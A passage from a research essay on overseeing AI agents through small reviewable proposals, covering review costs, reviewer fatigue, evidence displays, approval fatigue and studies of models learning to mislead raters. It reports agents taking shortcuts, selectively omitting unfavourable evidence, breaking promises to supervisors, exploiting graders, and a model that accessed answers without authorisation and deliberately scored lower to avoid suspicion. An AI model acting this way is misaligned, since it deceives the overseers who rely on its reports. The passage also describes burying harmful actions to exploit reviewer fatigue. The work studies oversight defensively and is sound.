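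Pansuriya and colleagues later found effort much harder to predict. They estimated the number of comments and the time until merging for pull requests by both people and agents. Their models explained 20% of the variation in comments and 12% of the variation in time, and were off by one comment and 24 hours on average. The two studies are compatible, because picking out the top fifth is easier than predicting an exact number. Much of the remaining variation probably depends on factors outside the proposal, such as whether the reviewer is on holiday.

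Pansuriya and colleagues also predicted whether maintainers would merge a pull request. Their best model had an F1 score of 0.958, barely above the 0.957 from guessing "merged" every time. Its AUC was 0.68. They recommend using such predictions only as advice.

### Matching review to the possible harm

The time lost to an accepted fault is a better reason for a long review than the number of comments a proposal might attract. In the calculation above, the best review time rose from 6 to 27 minutes when the time lost to a fault rose from 90 minutes to ten hours. AWS's *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends sorting actions into three levels by their impact and how easily someone can undo them. The agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions by itself and notifies a person about medium-risk ones. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. If nobody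 responds in time, the request goes to another reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default.

For the billing program, removing a comment that no longer applies might need no review, and deleting `price_to_text` might need ten minutes. Deleting the old field for amounts, which the company can't easily restore, might need half an hour and a second person. Agarwal and colleagues found that practitioners expect such a policy to shorten delays and a blanket requirement to lengthen them. Someone still has to assign the review levels, and ordinary software can do this only from crude signs such as which files a change touches. Under most such rules, the one-line change that kept users logged in for 30 days would count as harmless.

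### When more review makes things less safe

Sending every case to a person seems the cautious choice, but it may not be if the person gets tired. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this for an agent that asks permission before acting. A guard program scores the risk of 125 proposed actions, allows those below a threshold and sends the rest to a reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes for the first *C* cases. The chance of catching a dangerous action then falls by two percentage points with each further case, until it reaches 20%:

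reliability at case *n* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

| Cases before fatigue starts (*C*) | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each row, sending the reviewer fewer cases is safer because, although the guard lets some dangerous actions through without review, the reviewer is less tired when judging the rest. An attacker can exploit this fatigue by burying a harmful action among harmless ones. With a reviewer who tires after 25 cases and a guard that sends on 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When the guard sent on only 26%, the attack didn't begin to work until there were about 100 harmless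 actions.

Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and the result that too much review reduces safety follows from that assumption. A reviewer who never tired would do best to see everything. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, whereas a real one could take a break. Turan chose hard cases on purpose, and one person judged that 83 of the 125 needed approval or blocking, which is unlike an ordinary queue. The exact percentages therefore don't carry over to small proposals. The model does show why a team should check whether its reviewers' decisions get worse as they make more of them in a day before it sends them more.

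### Letting agents act and checking afterwards

If a person can easily undo a change, the agent could make it at once and someone could check a sample later. In the formula, accepting everything without review means that *r* and *q* are 0 and *m* is 1. With the original values, the saving is 0.79 × 60 − 0.21 × 90, or 28.5 minutes, which is a minute *more* than with review. The general condition for review to be worthwhile is:

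(1 − *p*)(1 − *m*)*L* > *r* + *pqw*

The left side is the loss review prevents, and the right side is the review time plus the sound work the reviewer wrongly rejects. In the example, review saves time overall only if an accepted fault wastes more than 98 minutes. If each fault wastes ten hours, acting without review would lose 79 minutes per change.

The result therefore depends on *L*, which can be large even when a change is reversible. Restoring `price_to_text` takes a minute, but it doesn't recall the wrong invoices that went out overnight. Faults may also do more harm when nobody reviews changes beforehand, because they stay in place longer and other work comes to depend on them.

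Checking only a sample of changes misses most faults. If the team checks one change in ten and the reviewer misses 40% of faults, it catches 6% of all faults. A sample is more useful for noticing that the agent has got worse. If the fault rate rose from 1% to 10% after an update, a reviewer who checks ten changes a week would have a 46% chance of finding a fault in the first week, compared with about 6% before the update. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests combining such audits with planted errors to test whether reviewers still notice faults. Planted errors would also let a team measure its own *m* instead of guessing it.

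Companies have become less willing to let agents act alone. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports two surveys by the news site VentureBeat. Among organisations that use autonomous agents, the share that let them change live systems without human review, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. In August, 32% already allowed this for specific low-risk cases. Of the organisations that test their AI before release, 61% had at least one agent or AI feature pass its tests and then fail in front of customers in the previous year. The size of the fall is uncertain because the respondents were volunteers, only 140 took part in August, and the two surveys asked different groups of people.

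A team can start with proposals and let the agent act alone once it has a good record, but the record has to be long. In an example where a fault wastes ten hours, Lijo calculates that checking stops being worthwhile when fewer than 0.85% of drafts are faulty. To be 95% confident of that, a team needs 352 checked drafts in a row without a fault, which would take about 16 months for an agent that makes one proposal each weekday. This assumes that the checks find every fault. If reviewers miss 40% of them, the team needs about 590 clean reviews, which would take more than two years. The team would also have to start again whenever it changed models.

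## How well people catch errors when evidence is supplied

The calculation of review time assumed that reviewers miss 40% of faulty proposals. Experiments in which people check AI answers suggest that this guess is roughly right. They also suggest that better displays of evidence have so far improved speed more clearly than accuracy. Most of these experiments involve web research or fact-checking, so their figures may not apply to reviews of program changes.

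### Picking the evidence out of a trace

Even a simple task can produce a trace that is too long to check. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents worked out which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and their log was 7,230 words long.

Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, went through 96 runs by web agents and marked every step a person would need to verify the answer. An average run had about 12 steps over five page visits, and only a quarter of all steps (297 of 1,177) counted as evidence. The rest were mostly page loading, scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

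Their program, HANSEL, makes this selection automatically once an agent has finished:

1. It converts the log into a list of steps, each with what the agent saw, its reasoning, its action and the page's address.
2. It groups consecutive steps at the same address into one page visit.
3. It gives a language model the user's question, the agent's answer and the grouped steps. The model picks the pages that led to the answer and the details that matter on each, leaving out blocked pages and abandoned plans.
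4. It opens each chosen page live, repeats the agent's searches, filters and scrolling, and highlights the evidence in red.

In one run, an agent looking for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit searched Highland Park instead. With HANSEL, a reviewer can see the wrong place name highlighted and correct it without losing the student filter or the price sorting.

HANSEL selected 227 of the 497 page visits. About 182 of those were among the 211 that the researchers had marked as evidence, for a precision of 80.2% and a recall of 86.3%. A reviewer who looked only at the selected visits would therefore miss about one in seven of those marked as evidence. About 16% of the highlighted details were also invalid, in some cases because the model had mistaken reasoning for text on the page.

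### Faster checks with similar accuracy

Zhang and colleagues then asked 14 people to check an agent's answers to eight questions, four with HANSEL and four with an ordinary display of the answer and its source links. Both displays included the step-by-step trace. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had five minutes to accept each answer or submit a better one.

| Measure | Ordinary display | HANSEL |
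|---|---|---|
| Average time, when the submitted answer was right | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Right answers submitted | 42 of 56 (75.0%) | 46 of 56 (82.1%) |
| Right answers submitted when the agent was right | 25 of 28 (89.3%) | 27 of 28 (96.4%) |
| Right answers submitted when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 (60.7%) | 19 of 28 (67.9%) |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The time saving is very unlikely to be due to chance. With HANSEL, participants completed half of their successful checks without opening a separate browser, compared with 2 of 42 with the ordinary display. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, and on the agent's wrong answers it was two checks out of 28. Participants who noticed an error but couldn't find the right answer also counted as wrong, so participants may have missed fewer errors than these figures suggest.

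Participants' confidence rose much more clearly than their accuracy. Some used the highlighted pages as a starting point for their own checks. Others checked only that the agent had taken the steps they expected, not whether it had taken them correctly. A researcher was present throughout every session, so people may check less carefully in everyday use.

### Listing requirements and assumptions

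Organising a trace around what the user asked for can also shorten it. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) developed such a display through three studies of 12 people each, reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, its actions and screenshots.

In the first study, participants used the original display while the agent worked on several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it.

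The next study compared three types of summary for finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with citations, and a specification. The specification listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | All answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
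| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display was tested with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty could explain these results. The participants' reasons are more informative, because people who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. Flowcharts make this mistake more likely because they can show that the agent consulted a staff directory without showing that the agent misread the entry.

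For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues attached the specification to the full trace. Clicking a requirement led to the matching text and screenshot, and a symbol showed whether the agent had met it, contradicted it or found too little information. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the original, and half of the answers were wrong.

Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the old one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers. They took an average of 230 seconds to catch an error with the new display and 271 with the old one. When they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one.

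The ticks may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement still got a tick if the agent wrongly reported it as met. A proposal form can avoid this by reserving ticks for claims that software has checked independently.

### What small samples can and cannot show

A study of a dozen people can reveal how a display fails. If three of them overlook an estimated price, that is enough to show that the problem is real. Such a study can also detect a large change in speed, especially if each person uses both displays.

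Measuring a miss rate takes many more people, because each check of a wrong answer gives only a yes or a no. If the 28 such checks per display in the HANSEL study were independent, the true effect on accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 18 percentage points worse to 32 points better. The researchers would have needed about 700 checks per display, or 350 people at two checks each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 61% to 68%.

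The studies therefore don't rule out that better displays reduce errors. The other effects that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found are also somewhat uncertain. Their 95% interval for the time saved in catching an error includes zero, and their interval for the rise in confidence when people missed an error only just excludes it. The rise in confidence is more believable because Zhang and colleagues also found one, with a different display and different people.

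### Evidence without a verdict

Researchers had seen some of these problems before agents became common. In 2023 Si and colleagues found that people relied too much on a language model's explanations when these were convincing but wrong, while retrieved passages didn't have this effect. Fok and Weld argued that an explanation helps people only if it lets them verify the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues treated overreliance as a trade-off, in which people accept an answer when checking it seems to take more effort than it is worth. This supports the small-proposal design, since evidence that is easier to check should make checking more worthwhile.

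In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. Human review may still be useful, but a reviewer who overrules a more accurate AI can easily do more harm than good.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) looks for cases where people can still improve on an AI fact-checker. The fact-checker, built at Google DeepMind, judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual paid raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI's judgment for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

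The team then tested nine ways of helping people with the hard cases, with about 72 people in each group. Only showing people the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, improved accuracy overall. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, people who saw this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than people without help (64.0% compared with 61.5%). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong. In another experiment, sending the hard cases to people who had only the evidence brought the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%.

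In a later round, after the raters had gained practice, their accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer made a measurable difference. Showing them the reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than no help. A maintainer who knows a program well may likewise gain less from supplied evidence than a newcomer.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, found a similar result with a different task. At Australia's national science agency, they had people check facts that an AI had extracted from science articles, about 30% of them incorrectly. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an AI explanation. People with the paragraphs worked faster than those with the full article and were similarly accurate. The explanations also saved time, but people who read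 them were less likely to detect errors. The model had been instructed to justify the answer, so its explanations resembled an agent's argument for its own proposal. The researchers suggest that the full article may be safer for complex answers.

A proposal form can show the evidence before the agent's argument, although the change itself still reveals what the agent recommends. For the duplicated function, the reviewer could see the code and outputs of both functions before reading the claim that the functions match.

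### How often people open the evidence

Reviewers may not look at the evidence they are given. In an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered hard factual questions with an AI's help. Each person got source links with four of the answers, and 189 people never clicked one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, so even those who checked were usually wrong. The people who clicked may also have been more careful to begin with.

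The explanations made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. With neither an explanation nor sources, people were right 21.8% of the time. An explanation alone lowered this to 17.2%, while sources alone raised it to 31.8%. With both, it was 23.1%, only slightly higher than with neither.

People open evidence much more often when it is on the same page. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people each checked eight claims. Each claim came with an AI verdict and two documents that opened within the page. 64% of people opened both documents for every claim, and three people opened none. The share who opened everything was 83% in the group without an explanation and 55% to 57% in the groups with one.

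Even so, people used 36% of the AI's wrong verdicts, compared with 73% of its right ones. Every group had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents helped. It does suggest that a short proposal should include the relevant passage or log lines and link to the rest. Including them is practical for a proposal with three claims but not for a report with 111 citations.

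### A right number from a wrong method

A reviewer can also look at the evidence and still miss the problem. In Passi and Singh's fieldwork, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory's rule was to average each fly's speeds and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly with plenty of data to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's average, so the result was within the permitted margin and the agent passed the test. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had produced the number.

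Another task was to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air at each moment of its walk. The lead researcher first looked at a graph of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so a mistake would be obvious if the two lines didn't alternate. But the graph can look right even when every label is one video frame off. This can happen without causing an error message when an agent moves data between the programming languages Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one.

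Someone who knows the method can design a form that requires evidence that would expose such mistakes. In the first case, the form could require a table of the average for each fly, which would have shown one fly's numbers repeated. In the second, it could require a few labels beside the matching video frames. Reviewers wouldn't need the whole trace for either check, but someone has to think of the check in advance.

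Some software developers also rely on shortcuts when reviewing agents' work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, reports that some treated test results as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct.

### Approval fatigue

By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, required users to approve commands and file edits. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by Anthropic, describes how users gradually stop paying attention to what they approve, which it calls approval fatigue. Perplexity also considers this a core weakness of permission prompts, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

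Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a coding study in which the company hired 1,053 professional testers without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

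The decline is consistent with fatigue, and it was measured, whereas Turan had to assume a fatigue curve. But about 83% of the dangerous commands got through even early on, so tiredness during the session can't be the main cause. Testers may have brought the habit of approving from their ordinary work. They also had less to lose, because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects.

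Anthropic used the trial to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 937 of the same dangerous commands (89.0%). The testers had refused six of the 116 that the check let through, so keeping the prompts as well would have raised the share stopped only to 89.6%.

Many users had already bypassed some or all of the permission prompts. About half of command-line users had written a rule to approve some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off. These users may still have been supervising the agent. The Singapore Consensus cites earlier measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often.

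### Judging one proposal instead of clearing many prompts

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Like a proposal, a plan covers a whole piece of work, which the user can compare with what they wanted. A permission prompt covers a single command that is usually harmless, so users rarely gain anything by reading it carefully.

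These figures don't prove that people catch more errors in plans than in commands. Plans may need changes more often, and a user may reject a sound plan after thinking of a better one. Finding out would require the same kind of trial, with faults hidden in plans.

Reviewing proposals can also become routine. If 21% of proposals are faulty, a reviewer who decides on twelve a day will receive two or three faulty ones. If the agent improves until only 1% are faulty, the reviewer will receive one about every eight working days, and nearly every careful review will end in approval. Passi and Singh warn that this can make highly reliable agents harder to oversee than unreliable ones.

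Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue more broadly in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reviewers' critical judgment and knowledge of the task may fade while they supervise agents. They build on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice people get at the work they must take over when it fails. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, and much of that evidence concerns AI use in general or other kinds of automation. If they are right, a team's miss rate could rise over the years even if the agent and the form stay the same.

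### Remedies for inattentive review

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Jain and colleagues cite experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which requiring an initial decision reduced overreliance. But people tended to dislike the designs that helped them most, so a team may have to require this step. Forming a complete view would also mean redoing much of the agent's work. For the duplicated function, the reviewer could instead look at the two pieces of code and write down which amounts might produce different results. If this takes two minutes, it saves at least as much time as it takes in the earlier time-saving example if it lowers the miss rate from 40% to about 29% or lower. Nobody appears to have tested it on proposals of this kind.

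Anthropic's trial shows that a team can safely plant errors to measure its miss rate. The testers saw the text of a dangerous command, but nothing dangerous could run if they approved it. For proposals, the output gate could discard a planted change after the reviewer's decision. At ten minutes per review, one planted error a day would take up about 8% of a two-hour review period. After 20 working days, a reviewer who had missed eight of 20 planted errors would have an estimated miss rate of 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%. Pooling results from several reviewers gives a more precise figure sooner.

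The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Irons and colleagues had a model write plausible wrong answers, then edited some so that their format and level of detail wouldn't reveal that they were wrong. A team can reuse errors its own reviewers once missed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest giving reviewers who miss errors a break, a change of task or more training. If reviewers are punished instead, they will probably spend their effort on spotting the tests.

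Rejection rates take less work to track but are harder to interpret. Suppose 21% of proposals are faulty, and a reviewer misses 40% of those and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones. The reviewer then rejects about 17% of all proposals. If this falls to 8%, the agent may have improved, with only 6% of its proposals now faulty, or the reviewer may now be missing 80% of the faults. Only planted errors or a second review can show which happened. Review time is another clue, since a reviewer who spends no longer on complicated proposals than on simple ones may have stopped reading closely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi caution that such records are a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure loses its value once people are judged by it. For example, a reviewer with a rejection target can meet it by returning sound work.

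The form can also show what the agent didn't examine. In the aquarium task, residents of Washington State could get different prices, but only two of the 12 participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived elsewhere. Stating that assumption on the form would have made it much easier to spot. HANSEL can also reveal that an agent answered from memory, because it then has no evidence pages to show. But when Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added assumptions and unmet requirements to their final display, people caught no more wrong answers than before. Some worried that a short list of assumptions meant others were missing.

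Such a list is more dependable when ordinary software can compile it. For the duplicated function, software can compare the files the agent searched with all the files in the company's programs and list the ones it skipped. The web has no complete list of pages to compare against. One participant in the final study could check only individual facts and described "sort of trusting the model is doing this complete search."

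## When the agent chooses evidence that misleads

A proposal can mislead even if every claim is true and every link leads to evidence that supports it. The agent decides what to test, which results to report and when to stop looking. A reviewer who opens every link therefore sees only what the agent selected. A claim that its cited evidence doesn't support is easier to catch, because the reviewer can discover the problem by opening the link.

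Suppose an agent reads eight customers' reports on the P2 pump. Six praise it, and two describe leaks after a year. A proposal that links only to the six gives the reviewer the wrong impression, even though it contains no false statement. The agent may have left out the other two to make acceptance more likely, or it may just have summarised badly.

The faulty matrix program that Sun and colleagues examined shows how convincing a partial record can look. The agent that wrote the program first tested it on 500 ordinary random matrices of each size without a failure, but its later stress test reported a failure. A proposal that cited only the first test would have linked to a genuine log that showed only successes.

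### Twenty tries and one success

Suppose a team asks an agent to make the billing program faster, and the agent tries 20 changes that have no effect. The speed test is noisy because the computer is also doing other work, so a useless change passes 5% of the time. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one change passes is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If the agent tries 20 changes and reports only the one that passed, the reviewer sees a small edit, a clear claim and a real test result. That result would be fairly good evidence if the agent had tried nothing else, but after 20 tries it is very weak evidence, because at least one change would probably have passed even if none of them worked.

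Several successes can mislead in the same way. If an agent tries three useless changes, the chance that all three pass is 1 in 8,000. If it tries 60, the chance that at least three pass is 58%. A proposal that shows only three passing changes looks the same in both cases.

Rerunning the test helps if the noise is different each time. A useless change that passed once has only a 5% chance of passing again, so one rerun cuts the chance of a false success from 64% to about 3%. But if the agent tries 20 rules for predicting which customers will pay late and checks them against last year's invoices, one rule may fit that year by luck, and it will fit just as well on every rerun. The reviewer needs invoices that the agent hasn't used, and the supply shrinks each time the agent sees the result of a check.

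### Reading silence as bad news

Two economists showed in 1981 that a sceptical reader can sometimes defeat this kind of selection. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines someone selling boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may leave a box unlabelled but can't put a false number on it. If buyers assumed that an unlabelled box held 50 apples, a seller with more than 50 would label the box. Unlabelled boxes would then hold fewer than 50, so buyers would lower their guess, and a seller with 40 would want a label too. This continues until buyers treat an unlabelled box as empty and read "at least six" as exactly six. The seller then does best by stating the true number.

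Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman with *N* pieces of data about a product. He also considers a buyer who can take in only *k* of them, in which case the salesman reports the *k* most favourable and the buyer assumes that none of the rest is better than the worst one reported. A reviewer reading a small proposal is in much the same position, but can treat the three tests in a proposal as the best of 60 only if they know that the agent ran 60. Milgrom notes that his main result assumes the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests studying sellers whose *N* nobody can verify, but doesn't do so himself.

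The assumptions are much less realistic for an agent's proposal than for a box of apples:

| Assumption | Box of apples | Agent's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The sender can't lie | The buyer can count the apples after the sale | True of results that software recorded, but not of "I found nothing else" |
| The reader knows what information the sender has | Buyers know that the seller has counted | The reviewer may not know which tests the agent ran or which pages it opened |
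| Reporting and checking are free | A label takes a second to read | Each extra result takes review time |
| The sender responds to scepticism | Silence lowers the price | The agent changes only if its instructions, its training or a rejection makes it change |

The second assumption causes the most trouble. Suppose 20% of an agent's changes mishandle refunds. The agent tests refunds in half of its proposals, chosen without regard to the fault, and reports the test only if it passes. If the reviewer knew that the agent always tested refunds, they could conclude that any proposal without a reported test had failed. But since the agent tests only half of its proposals, most of those without a reported test were never tested, and the missing report raises the chance of a fault only from 20% to 33%. Rejecting every proposal without a reported test would reject twice as many sound changes as faulty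 ones.

Economists have found the same weakness in markets. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, explained why managers are reluctant to release information by allowing for the possibility that a manager has none. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's test is occasionally inconclusive, so a seller with a bad result can stay silent and pass for one with no result.

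Readers may also fail to infer that withheld information is unfavourable. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A reviewer who never learns what an agent left out doesn't get that feedback.

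Grossman also considers cases where describing quality is impractical. A doctor can't teach a patient four years of medicine, but can offer a guarantee against the illness coming back. An agent has no money to lose, so a guarantee from the agent itself would mean little. The company that sells the agent could promise refunds for faulty changes, which would give the company a reason to find out what its agent leaves out.

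### Training that rewards persuasion

Developers often train language models on people's ratings of their answers. A model can earn better ratings by being right more often or by looking right more often. If the raters miss errors, training reinforces both.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on models that are small and old by today's standards. The models answered questions about long texts and wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and earned more for judging correctly.

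| Output and training signal | Rise in overall approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, scored by a model of people's ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Answers, scored by a model of general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, scored by two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

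Judges approved outputs more often after training, although the outputs were hardly more correct. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so the rise wasn't due to laziness. Some wrong answers included invented statistics. Others quoted the text selectively and were hard to reject even for people who checked the quotations. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five tests a judge wrote, whereas earlier ones typically failed the first.

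In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues used two simple tests to imitate human judgment, instead of training the model on actual ratings. They chose these tests because people in a pilot study had relied on similar ones. When they rewarded true correctness instead, the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often, so the cause seems to be the flawed signal rather than training itself. A team that accepts proposals because they pass a few easy tests creates a similar incentive.

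Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to train a model to write solutions that are easy to check. They used school mathematics problems with known answers. A model that they rewarded only for right answers became more accurate, but people with 45 seconds per solution found its work harder to judge. Their alternative repeats two steps:

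1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. A larger model, the prover, practises two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns rewards for right solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong ones that do.

The next verifier then trains on a mixture that includes the new solutions. Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and people judged them faster and more reliably. They were still less accurate than those of the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax, and suggest that a model could avoid it by keeping its working separate from its proof that the answer is right, as a small proposal does. The method also produced a prover whose deliberate errors became subtler with each round.

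More recent work tests whether training teaches models to follow their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, examined intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They further trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish a programming task.

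A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 tests, the grader's average influence grew during training, while results for conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. The growth was uneven, with mixed results on two of the four main tests. These versions aren't the o3 that OpenAI released, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a finished product would break a promise.

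The output gate and the reviewer can act as the grader for an agent that writes proposals. Satisfying them produces good work as long as they reward what the team needs. Otherwise, the agent may meet the letter of a target but not its purpose, or tailor its work to the person checking it. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report of a model that gained unauthorised access to the right answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An agent could also do worse work than it is capable of without saying so, and a tidy proposal would not reveal this.

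### Evidence recorded by other software

If the software around the agent records each test and page visit, the agent can't invent a result or edit a log. In the system built by Sun and colleagues, every claim about an action points to a recorded event and carries a digest, a short code computed from the event's contents. Software recomputes the digest and rejects the claim if the two differ. The record also includes failures that the agent leaves out of its proposal. Most of the extra work is in setting up the recording, storing the logs and protecting any private data in them.

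A record of what the agent did can't show the result of a test the agent never ran, and it may not show repeated tries. An agent might write one script that tests 20 changes and prints only the best result, which the log would show as a single command. The team can avoid this by accepting speed measurements only from its own test program, which handles one change at a time and counts every request. The agent could still try changes privately first, but the official test would then measure the winning change again.

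### A full list of attempts

Software can use these records to add a line to the proposal, such as "20 changes tested, 1 passed". The line takes a few seconds to read and shows the reviewer that the one success may be luck. The reviewer can then ask for a stricter test. If a useless change passed only 0.25% of the time, the chance that at least one of 20 useless changes passed would fall back to about 5%. But a stricter test needs more runs and rejects more of the changes that help.

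The count of attempts has to cover the whole task, not just one run. Suppose the agent tries one useless change every weekday and submits a proposal only when the test passes. Each proposal truthfully reports one attempt, yet the agent still has a 64% chance of submitting a useless change within 20 working days. The chance is the same if 20 agents try one change each. Someone has to decide which attempts belong together, because software can't always tell. A team shouldn't treat a long list of attempts as a fault in itself, since that would favour agents that settle for their first idea.

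### A required field for contrary evidence

The form can require the agent to enter the best evidence against its proposal, or "none found" if it has none, and software can compare that entry with the record. If the gate rejects any proposal that omits a failed test, the reviewer no longer has to guess whether the agent left one out. This comes close to meeting the condition that Grossman's and Milgrom's results require, at least for tests run through the team's software. The gate should check only for tests that the final version failed, because an agent that repairs its own mistakes will have many failures from earlier versions.

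The field adds a few lines to every review, and an agent can fill it with a weak objection that it can easily answer. Software can match a failed test to an entry, but it can't reliably tell which of forty web pages contradicts a claim. A specific question leaves less room for filler. For the pump, the form could ask for the most serious customer complaint. For a change to the billing program, it could ask which kinds of invoice the agent didn't test. An agent that never searched for complaints can still truthfully answer "none found", so the form should also ask where the agent looked.

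### A second system that looks for counterexamples

A second system can search for problems the first agent never looked for. A counterexample such as the failing matrix is useful even if the reviewer trusts neither system, because anyone can rerun it. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, and searching can take far longer than the original work.

The second system may also miss the same faults as everyone else. Suppose it misses 20% of faults and the reviewer misses 40%. If their misses are independent, 8% of faults get past both. If the reviewer misses every fault that the system misses, 20% get past both. In the study by Wen and colleagues, wrong programs passed the simple tests people thought of. Such programs would also get past a second system that wrote the same kind of test.

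Two copies of one model are especially likely to share errors. In the trial with a working agent, Sun and colleagues used the same model for the agent and its checker. Withholding the agent's account from the part that writes the requirements stops that part from copying the agent's excuses, but doesn't correct a misunderstanding they already share. Sun and colleagues list a mix of different reviewers as a future improvement.

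Kirchner and colleagues found that verifiers trained with roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power became harder to fool over successive rounds, but a verifier of the prover's own size didn't. They suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model, though they can't rule out badly chosen training settings. A model from another company may have different weaknesses, but it may also have learned from much of the same text. Ordinary software that tries random inputs doesn't share a model's misreadings, although someone still has to define what counts as a wrong result.

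### Random deep audits

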